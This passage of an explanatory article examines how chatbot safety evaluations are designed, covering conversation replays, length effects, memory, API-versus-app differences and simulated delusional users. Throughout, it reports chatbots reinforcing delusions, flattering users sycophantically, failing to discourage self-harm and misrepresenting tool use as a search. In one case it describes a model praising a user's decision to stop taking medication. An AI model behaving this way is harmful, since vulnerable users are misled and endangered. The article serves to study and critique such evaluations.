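They also tested whether a longer history changes the replies of one model, GPT-5.4, by including up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 30.0% with no extra messages.

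A longer history usually also contains more bad replies for a model to imitate. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

y = α + β₁ × (N ÷ 100) + β₂ × (p ÷ 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the reply shows a given behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show it. If length mattered only because it changed p, β₁ would be zero. Instead, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship behaviour, such as romantic interest, by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

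The researchers conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour, but the equation doesn't fully establish this. p is 0.5 whether five of ten earlier replies endorsed a delusion or 100 of 200 did, although the model has 20 times as many examples to imitate in the second case. The equation attributes the effect of those extra examples to length. It also leaves out what the user wrote in the added messages.

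Longer histories also come only from longer conversations, so tests that use them may involve different users from tests with shorter histories. For two results, on delusional behaviour and on discouraging violence, Moore and colleagues addressed this by also following the same set of conversation stretches throughout.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o's rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3% in the rerun and 86.2% in the original transcripts, which also include replies by other models. Both figures are averages over four behaviours, including endorsing a delusion. Part of the 36-point gap would exist even if ChatGPT's product features, such as its memory and system prompt, had no effect.

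Some of the bad behaviour in the chosen stretches was due to chance. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 50% chance of endorsing a delusion, and researchers keep only the ten-reply stretches with at least eight endorsements. About 5% of stretches qualify, with an average endorsement rate of 82%. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, its average rate falls back to 50%, even though neither the chatbot nor the product has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

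In this invented example, luck explains the whole gap. In real transcripts, some conversations reliably lead to bad replies and would do so again on a rerun, so selection probably explains only part of the 36 points.

The rerun also lacked the product's system prompt, the messages from before the 20-message stretch, and any memories from other chats that the chatbot could use in the original conversations. It used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept changing the model in 2025, including with the sycophantic update that April.

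Moore and colleagues infer that replays may underestimate how often chatbots behave this way in real products. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show by how much. They would need to rerun the same version of GPT-4o on randomly chosen stretches of conversation to measure the effect of selection, and add the product's features back one at a time to measure their effect.

Comparisons between the rerun models avoid most of these problems, because they all received the same histories in the same set-up. But the selection of histories can still favour some models, since the researchers mostly chose stretches where GPT-4o had gone wrong. A model with different weaknesses might do badly in conversations that weren't included. GPT-4o may therefore look worse next to Claude or Gemini than it would if the histories included failures from all three models.

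### Does more history make newer models safer?

Nicholls and colleagues found that a delusional history made GPT-5.2 and Claude more protective, while Moore and colleagues found that extra history made GPT-5.4 less protective. The results may be compatible because the two teams measured different parts of a conversation.

GPT-5.2's improvement came in the first 50 turns, and its scores changed little after that. In *DelusionEval*, even the tests with no added history can include up to 19 earlier messages from the same stretch. If a model can detect from the first few dozen messages that a user is unwell, much of the improvement could already be present in those tests. Hundreds more messages might then gradually make the model write more like the rest of the conversation. Claude's drop from 2.79 to 2.47 between turns 50 and 116 would fit this account, but it could easily be due to chance.

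The user's latest message may also matter. Lee's test messages were alarming and, together with the history, left little doubt that he was ill, but many messages from real users are bland. In one *DelusionEval* example, the user writes only "Of course", and Gemini 3.1 Pro responds with a map of the "Great Weave" and the beings who hold the multiverse together. A user message like "Of course" contains no warning sign, so the easiest response is to continue as before.

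The scores also count different things. The delusional category in *DelusionEval* includes endorsing delusions, false claims about the chatbot's abilities, claims that it is sentient, and talk about metaphysical themes. Without added history, GPT-5.4 brought in metaphysical themes in 41.1% of its replies to the relevant histories but endorsed delusions in only 1.2%. A 4-point rise in the category could therefore come from more talk about metaphysical themes, with no increase in endorsing delusions, though the fall in discouraging harm is harder to dismiss.

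Finally, the two tests of depth had no model in common, and GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 may behave differently. Running one model on both Lee's conversation and the real histories, at the same depths and with the same scoring, would show which of these explanations is right.

### Words the model never wrote

The main objection to replays is that the model has to continue from replies it might never have written. Another chatbot might have told Lee to see a doctor at turn 10, and the conversation in which Anima claims to be conscious would never have happened. That chatbot's reply at turn 117 would then be weak evidence of how it treats its own users. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their histories may put a model in a situation it would never reach in a typical conversation.

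The model also receives the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic, which calls the technique prefilling, compared it in December 2025 to "steering a ship that's already moving". The company had newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared as feedback on older Claude models. It also tested the models on single messages and on other multi-turn conversations. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

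| Model | Single high-risk message | Several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The tests used different scenarios, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. The models were almost equal on single messages, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were 55 points apart when continuing an older model's conversation.

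Anthropic's tests of sycophancy show that replays alone can be misleading, in this case by making Opus 4.5 look highly sycophantic. When models continued a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. But in live tests, where another Claude model acted out a scenario over dozens of exchanges, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Together, the results suggest that Opus 4.5 seldom starts flattering people but has trouble stopping once an earlier model has done so.

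Even this conclusion is uncertain because Anthropic did not limit the replayed conversations to those with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, sometimes more than users liked.

Continuing a conversation that another model began can also make a model look safer than it is. If the earlier chatbot claimed to be conscious and helped a user plan experiments on reality, the new model may easily recognise that something has gone wrong. Its own mistakes might be milder and build up more slowly, without an obvious warning sign. Opus 4.5 recovered from most of the conversations about suicide and self-harm but from few of those in the sycophancy test, as one would expect if obvious danger is easier to notice.

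Anthropic has since used the method to check whether training reduced sycophancy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Anthropic created training scenarios based on the ways users push back, then had new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Because so much else changes between versions, Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios.

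New versions can also be worse than earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report published with the models, Anthropic notes some regressions in how they respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on Claude.ai largely fixed these. A replay without that prompt, like those of December 2025, would show the regressions but not the effect of the changes.

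Nicholls and colleagues defend replays by pointing out that people do continue old conversations after a company changes the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, its successor could end up continuing conversations that contained GPT-4o's replies. For people who continue such conversations, it matters in practice whether the new model can recover from the old one's mistakes, and a replay tests this directly.

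It is also possible to measure how much difference inherited words make. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had a newer model write a new one. Let r(X → Y) be the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with model Y. The researchers compared

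r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) with r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4)

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in the same test set-up on both sides, so the difference between the two rates measures the effect of whose conversations it continues. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tools, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test set-up and the real product caused larger errors. For one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

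In this setting, words inherited from another model seem to be a smaller problem than missing parts of the product. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and their conversations are probably more alike than GPT-4o's and Claude's. A factor of 2.5 would also be enough to explain many of the gaps between models in *DelusionEval*.

Unlike the studies of delusions, OpenAI's replays use a random sample of recent conversations, so common situations count for more than rare ones, as they do in practice. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Outsiders can do something similar with public chat collections, though less accurately.

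But random samples contain few people in crisis. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, a sample of 100,000 messages would include about ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company also says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model reinforced a delusion in 4% of its replies to messages with such signs, that would be one message in 250,000, which is too rare for the method to measure.

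## How length, memory and the product around the model change behaviour

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, and added that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Because the model's weights stay fixed during a chat, only the training's effect on the replies can weaken. The company did not explain why this happens.

A conversation's three-hundredth message differs from its third in several ways. The model has more text to process, and some of it may be harmful, such as a delusional theory and the model's own praise for it. The user has described their situation a little at a time instead of all at once. The product may have saved notes about the user or moved the chat to another model. These problems need different remedies, although people describe them all as the effect of long conversations. For example, cutting old messages helps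 if length is the problem, but not if a saved note is causing it.

Many tests change several of these factors at once. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 longer histories in *DelusionEval*, the extra messages also contained more of the users' beliefs. OpenAI's progress figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In May 2026, the company reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others, but it didn't say which feature of long conversations the model now handles better. It also gave no starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

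### The same task in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested one of these explanations with an unusually good control. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving word problems, and split each into small pieces of information. They then gave every task to the models in three ways:

- The original version put the whole task in one message.
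- The split version revealed at most one piece per message, and the model replied each time.
- The joined version listed all the pieces in one message.

In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user might mention the melting last. A model that has already answered "3 hours" then has its own mistake in the conversation history.

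Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the pieces of a task were spread over a conversation than when the model was given the original task. When the same pieces were joined in a single message, scores were 95.1% of the original. The loss must therefore come from spreading the pieces over a conversation, rather than from garbling the tasks or losing information when splitting them.

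The number of messages made little difference. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, and two were enough to cause the problem. A test of "long conversations" may therefore detect a weakness that is already present at the second message.

Splitting the tasks reduced the models' reliability more than their performance in good runs. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even at the least random sampling setting, GPT-4o's gap was around 30 points on split tasks, compared with 2.8 on the original ones.

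Repeating the information helped only partly. At the end of some split conversations, the simulated user restated every piece in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this reminder, 59.1 without it, and 90.9 when it got all the pieces joined in one message with no conversation before it. The reminder and the joined message had the same content, so the 14-point gap between 76.6 and 90.9 probably comes from the earlier conversation.

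These results are from 2025. Newer models do better, but their scores still drop when a task is split across messages. Li and colleagues compared original and split tasks again in 2026. On a 100-point scale, splitting the tasks lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest scores on the original tasks but not the smallest loss, so skill at single messages doesn't guarantee skill in conversation. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of the performance they had when the messages were joined into one, and proposes training that also rewards models for holding back an answer.

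None of these tasks involved a distressed user, but people often reveal distress in pieces too. Someone might ask for help with a theory, mention an hour later that they have stopped sleeping, and later still that they have stopped taking their medication. A model that treated the theory as a creative project from the start might continue to do so despite the later messages. Laban and Hayashi's control would work here too. If a model identifies the danger when all three facts are in one message but misses it when they are spread out, it is failing to connect warning signs that it can otherwise recognise.

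### The model's own earlier replies

The split version also fills the history with the model's own premature answers. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the tasks had lowered the average score by about 18.6 points, so removing the model's earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

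The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 points on coding tasks, presumably because the model needed the code it had already written. On tasks scored simply as right or wrong, the change turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of the failures might also have succeeded on an ordinary rerun.

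In 264 conversations, replacing earlier replies with one word raised scores by 6.9 points, and replacements padded to the original length raised them by 6.8. If length had been the problem, padding should have cancelled much of the gain, so the content of the earlier replies must matter.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, and how far the replaced reply was from the end made little difference. Because they tried about six replacements per conversation, some of the improvements were probably luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

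### Two weeks of real conversations

To study sycophancy, it is natural to compare a model that has no information about the user with one that has weeks of their conversations in its context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each, and their conversation histories averaged 34,416 tokens.

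The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An LLM judge counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models replied with no context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

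| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini's sycophancy rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%. In percentage points, this is almost three times GPT-4.1 Mini's increase, but GPT-4.1 Mini was already sycophantic in 73% of replies and could rise by at most 27 points. As a share of the maximum possible increase for each model, the increases are similar, at 64% for Gemini, 59% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 52% for Claude.

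A profile had a larger effect than the history it summarises on three of the five models, even though it is much shorter, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the student. Testing the instruction and the profile separately would show whether they are right.

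In the most informative condition, the researchers gave the model unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks, joined together to match the length of each student's history. This text contains nothing about the student, so the model can't be adapting to the student. If sycophancy still rises, a long conversation is enough to cause it. Subtracting this increase from the increase with the student's real history gives an estimate of how much the personal content adds.

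With the borrowed conversations, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Personal content therefore added about 3 points for Gemini, 10 for Llama and nothing for GPT-4.1 Mini. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long histories. The researchers excluded 55% of the borrowed histories and 38% of the real ones.

Even the borrowed conversations don't isolate length completely, since they are full of polite, cooperative replies that a model might imitate. The kind of text also seems to matter. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions before a test message, inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 points across 14 models. Conversations that revealed a person's personality and interests raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that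 person was not the user in the test. A profile of a different person had little effect.

Extra text can also weaken the effect of a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 6.97-point rise with the user's own profile, but the rise fell to 3.87 points when the technical questions came between the profile and the test message. Across models, the rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The users were synthetic, and the researchers had written the questions to tempt a model into agreeing, so these figures don't show how often people encounter the problem.

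Jain and colleagues also studied what they call perspective sycophancy, where a model frames information to suit the user's views without openly agreeing. Students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own politics, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on average. But when the model had guessed the student's politics very accurately, the match was about a quarter to half a point closer than when it had no understanding of them. This form of sycophancy seems to depend on what the history reveals, although students whose politics are easy to guess may differ in other ways.

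### Memory across chats

Memory can turn an interaction-level effect into a system-level one. If a user gets a chatbot to agree with a claim on Monday and the product saves that claim, it can affect Tuesday's replies even if the user's messages that day contain no sign of it.

*PersistBench* (2026) tests this by storing strongly biased or false beliefs in memory and then asking an objective question. Models may repeat the bias even without any pressure in the current chat. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies were more deferential and agreeable in wording with memory switched on, across users with very different backgrounds. Its prompt also told the model to use the memories where relevant, so, as in the student experiment, the effect of the stored facts is mixed with the effect of an instruction.

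Stored information can correct a model as well as mislead it. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), accurate memories led models to correct 72% to 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions. With a memory system called Zep, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% in the ordinary case to 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back in the stored conversation. It also fell sharply when the user had admitted the mistake. A sceptical reply can therefore protect the user from sycophancy in later chats, as long as the memory system saves the objection along with the claim.

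These experiments use memory systems that researchers can inspect. Companies don't make their own memory systems available through the API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to a model directly. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) therefore asked 800 people to paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the prompt requested company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers through the API but 35% of answers in people's own accounts. Giving the API model short descriptions of invented users also made its answers more varied, which suggests that personalisation at least partly explains the difference. The study shows that answers differ between users, but not that they become more sycophantic.

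### ChatGPT through the API and in the app

Even with memory switched off, an app can add a system prompt, filters and other features to the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT in the app with the API versions that OpenAI offers for testing its chat models. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user without a script, as a trusting person open to strange ideas. They ran 56 conversations, one for each combination of 14 opening messages, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) and two routes (API and app). The opening messages covered subjects such as conspiracies and signs of mania. Each conversation had 20 turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply.

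For the app conversations, research assistants used temporary chats, which have no memory, and copied every message by hand. Two assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
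| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse. The GPT-5 difference in negative behaviours is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the conversations are independent, so it may well be chance. Its drop in positive behaviours is larger but still uncertain. The data do support a statistical interaction between product and model, meaning that the app helped GPT-4o more than it helped GPT-5. Vishwarupe and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in a test of 180 transcripts when they changed only the system prompt.

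The measured improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also depends on whether the models are tested through the API or the app. GPT-5's negative score was 10.75 points lower than GPT-4o's through the API but only 5.14 points lower in the app, so someone who tested only through the API would have overestimated app users' gain by a factor of two.

The gap between GPT-4o in the app and through the API also shrank during the conversation. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions and escalated from the start, while in the app it did so less at first but about as much after roughly turn 15. A five-turn test would therefore have overstated how protective the app was. The app's instructions may lose influence as the history grows, though the experiment can't confirm this.

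Kirgis and colleagues could not identify which part of the app caused the differences. OpenAI might have trained the two versions differently or used different system prompts and filters. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. A user who had selected GPT-4o could then get a safer answer because the product had switched to a model with different weights. That answer would not be evidence of how GPT-4o behaves.

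A larger comparison found that the app can also make a model's behaviour worse. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same single messages to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in spring 2026. They sent each message through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other and with memory off. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. To test sycophancy, they described each personal conflict twice, with the moral roles reversed, and checked whether the model sided with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the app than through the API, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often.

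The researchers tested the most obvious explanation, the app's system prompt, by adding publicly circulated prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. The average gap in scores only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But the published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and Haiku, which had the largest gap, was not among the five. The researchers also could not verify that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so part of the apparent product effect may be a difference in weights.

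### The same name two months later

Even two tests through the same API can involve different models. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the automated test they had adapted. Both sets used the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both. The API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but about ten times as much positive behaviour as negative in October.

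GPT-4o's API results had hardly changed, so the test procedure is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The most likely explanation is an update. According to OpenAI's documentation, this API version points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change while its name stays the same. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights or some hidden instruction.

Such an update can easily be mistaken for a product effect. If a researcher had compared the API in August with the app in October, GPT-5 would have looked far safer in the app, and the researcher would have credited the app's safeguards. In the same month, the two scored much closer together, with the API version slightly better.

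### Blaming the model or the user for the product

Testing a model without the product around it can lead investigators to the wrong cause in two ways. They may blame the model for behaviour that the product prevents, as an API test of GPT-4o would partly have led them to do. They may also clear the model and blame the user. For example, a user might complain that a chatbot endorsed their theory about secret messages. If its replies depended on a saved note that doesn't appear in the transcript, an investigator who sends the user's side of the chat to the model through the API may get sober replies and conclude that the user exaggerated or steered the chatbot in an earlier chat.

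To check, the investigator would need to rerun the conversation with the same version of the model and add the missing parts one at a time, first the system prompt, then the saved memories, then the filters and any switching between models. If the endorsement returns when the memories are restored, it came through the product's memory, even if the saved note was based on the user's own words. Running a second model with the same memories would show whether the weights also matter.

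The investigator should also test the parts in combination, because a saved note may do harm only when the system prompt includes an instruction to use it. At present only the companies can do all of this, since they alone have the stored notes, the hidden instructions and the old versions. Outsiders can compare whole products on the same day. They can also include an older model whose behaviour they already know, to check that the test itself hasn't changed.

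## When user and model respond to each other

A replay shows how a model responds to a given conversation history. In a live conversation, a real or simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the model's replies also influence which histories it must respond to later.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue systems, describes this as a difference between two distributions of histories. One comes from recorded conversations, and the other from the model's own conversations with its users. To see why this matters, suppose that two models both give a bad reply 2% of the time after a calm history and 40% of the time after an intense one. A replay in which half the histories are intense gives both models a failure rate of

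0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

In live use, one model tends to calm its users, so only 5% of its histories are intense. The other excites them, and 70% of its histories are intense. Their failure rates are then

Calming model: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

Exciting model: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 40% = 28.6%

The replay does not detect this difference because a reply can excite a user without counting as a bad reply. Live simulations and real chat logs can each partly show whether real models differ in this way.

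### Delusional users and distressed users

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues compared live conversations with users who were both distressed and delusional to live conversations with users who were only distressed. They collected 40 published cases from news reports, court filings and clinical papers, and had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Ten depend on the chatbot emotionally, eleven believe that it is conscious, and nine believe they have a spiritual mission. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each person for 16 turns, where a turn is a user message and its reply.

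The user's distress followed one of three schedules. In the balanced schedule, the user spent four turns without distress, four with mild distress and four with distress that disrupted daily life. In the last four turns, the user also hinted at suicide, self-harm or violence. The other two schedules each extended one of the middle phases to eight turns. Each user went through every schedule twice, once with a delusion and once without, and both conversations began with the same turns.

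An LLM judge scored the replies of six models. When the user was delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. In the distress-only controls, the rate was below 6% for every model.

For these figures, the judge also counted replies that carried on the conversation without addressing the false belief, so "confirmed" is a strong word for some of them. The low rates in the controls were almost guaranteed, because a user without a delusion gives the model nothing to confirm. Referral to outside help is a fairer comparison, since both kinds of user need it by the end. The table gives the share of replies in the last four turns that directed the user to professional or social support.

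| Model | Distressed only | Distressed and delusional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

On this measure, the models already differed widely when users were distressed but not delusional. Adding a delusion lowered OLMo's rate by 30 points but raised Llama-3.3-70B's by 8. A model that detects a delusion can treat it as an extra warning sign. Claude directed delusional users to help in 67% of its replies as soon as they showed mild distress, while OLMo and Qwen hardly ever did so at any stage.

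Besides having the delusion, the delusional version of each user wrote messages about 7 to 11 words longer than the control's. But in the last four turns it used at least as many words associated with suicide, so a weaker warning signal is unlikely to explain the missing referrals.

The study is good evidence that the choice of model matters and that its effect depends on the user. It doesn't show that feedback matters, because the researchers didn't run a version in which the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. The simulated users could also react only partly to the model, because their distress rose on schedule however well it replied, and no reply could prevent the crisis. The researchers also instructed delusional users to become more convinced whenever the chatbot validated their beliefs, so they assumed that part of the feedback loop.

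### Recognising distress without acting on it

A model might fail to direct a delusional user to help because it doesn't recognise the user's distress. To check, Aquilina and colleagues had the models rate the user's distress before each reply. In the last four turns, the models chose the highest rating for 94% to 100% of messages from users who were only distressed and 88% to 99% of messages from delusional users. OLMo and Qwen recognised the distress of both groups about equally well, yet seldom directed the delusional users to help. The researchers call this the recognition–intervention gap.

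The ratings show what the models can recognise when asked. The models may not have made the same assessment in the ordinary conversations, where nobody asked them to.

Even an explicit assessment did not always change the reply. In one conversation, a simulated widow had stopped taking her blood pressure medication and asked the chatbot not to call anyone. Qwen's assessment noted a clear intention to die. Although this assessment was in the prompt for the reply, Qwen promised to respect her wish and praised her courage. She was one of the controls without a delusion, so this mismatch between assessment and reply is not limited to delusional users.

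The researchers tested seven changes to the prompt on the four open models. Asking for a distress rating first multiplied the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 0.36 among the controls. Among delusional users, the effect was

0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97

or practically nothing. The 2.69 is the statistical interaction, the factor by which the effect of the prompt differed between the two groups.

A different prompt had the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to reply. This was the only change that significantly reduced delusion confirmation. Writing advice without first assessing distress or delusion didn't increase referrals, which suggests that the models can give a suitable reply but need something to trigger it.

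The check was unreliable, though. OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users without delusions. A product that relied on these models to detect delusions would often fail to help the people who needed it, or treat distressed users as delusional.

### The "narrative debt" hypothesis

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each time a model accepts a delusional premise, it becomes harder for the model to challenge that premise later. They call this buildup "narrative debt". In one conversation, a student who believes the chatbot is conscious says they no longer go to the dining hall, and Qwen praises this withdrawal as deliberate. Four turns later, the student mentions self-harm, and Qwen describes it as a way of connecting.

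To look for this pattern more widely, the researchers had GPT-5.4 label 1,200 replies from 50 matched pairs of conversations. They counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises before each reply in the crisis phase. After four or more such replies in a row, the models directed 60.3% of distressed users to help, but only 23.9% of delusional users. Longer runs of acceptance correlated with fewer referrals for delusional users (−0.44) and slightly more for distressed users (+0.26). Longer runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer referrals in both groups.

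These correlations don't show that anything builds up, because they combine replies from all six models. Suppose one model always accepts the premise and never refers anyone to help, while another always questions it and always makes a referral. Combining their replies would produce a perfect negative correlation even if neither model changed during the conversation. The turn-by-turn results also fit the hypothesis poorly. If OLMo and Qwen had gradually lost the ability to intervene, they should have intervened more at first, but their referral rates with delusional users were close to zero throughout.

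Comparing the timetables does not settle the matter either, because delusional users spent eight turns in the middle phases on one timetable and ten on the others, a difference too small to reveal much about accumulation. A better test would take a conversation just before the crisis and rewrite the model's earlier replies so that they question the delusion. If the same model then directs the user to seek help, its earlier acceptance of the delusion was part of the problem.

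### Diverging histories

Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their comparisons between prompts. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so conversations that begin the same way soon diverge. Suppose one prompt leads the model to question a belief at turn 5, and the user becomes less certain. By turn 13, the model is replying to a milder message than it would have received under the ordinary prompt. Its better score at turn 13 then comes partly from the prompt's effect on that reply and partly from the easier conversation its earlier replies created.

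The combined effect is the useful one for a company deciding which prompt to use from the start. Fresh and Shin call it the effect of a policy, the rule that produces replies throughout a conversation. They warn that it averages over conversations that may differ greatly from person to person. The company also can't learn from the combined effect whether adding the prompt would help in a conversation that has already gone wrong.

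The researchers suggest replaying fixed histories or branching several replies from the same point. To branch a conversation, the experimenter copies it up to the user's message at, say, turn 13, and has the model answer that message under each prompt. Because the histories are identical, differences between the replies come from the prompts or from chance. The simulated user can then continue each copy for several turns, which shows where each reply leads.

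Branching costs more than running each conversation once. With the balanced timetable, the original design needs

30 people × 2 versions × 8 prompts × 16 turns = 7,680 replies

from each model, counting the ordinary prompt as one of the eight. Suppose the experimenter instead branches each conversation at three points, tries all eight prompts, runs every branch five times to average out chance, and continues it for four turns. That takes

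30 × 2 × 3 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 28,800 replies

plus as many messages from the simulated user, and the LLM judge has to score all the replies. These branches would all start from conversations under one prompt. Starting from conversations under each of the eight would take eight times as many. Trying every prompt at each of the last 12 turns would create 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible paths, so an experimenter has to choose a few points at which to branch.

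### Changing one message

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used branching to test the effect of single messages. Its simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. For each of the 30 combinations, a simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, with a turn being a message and its reply.

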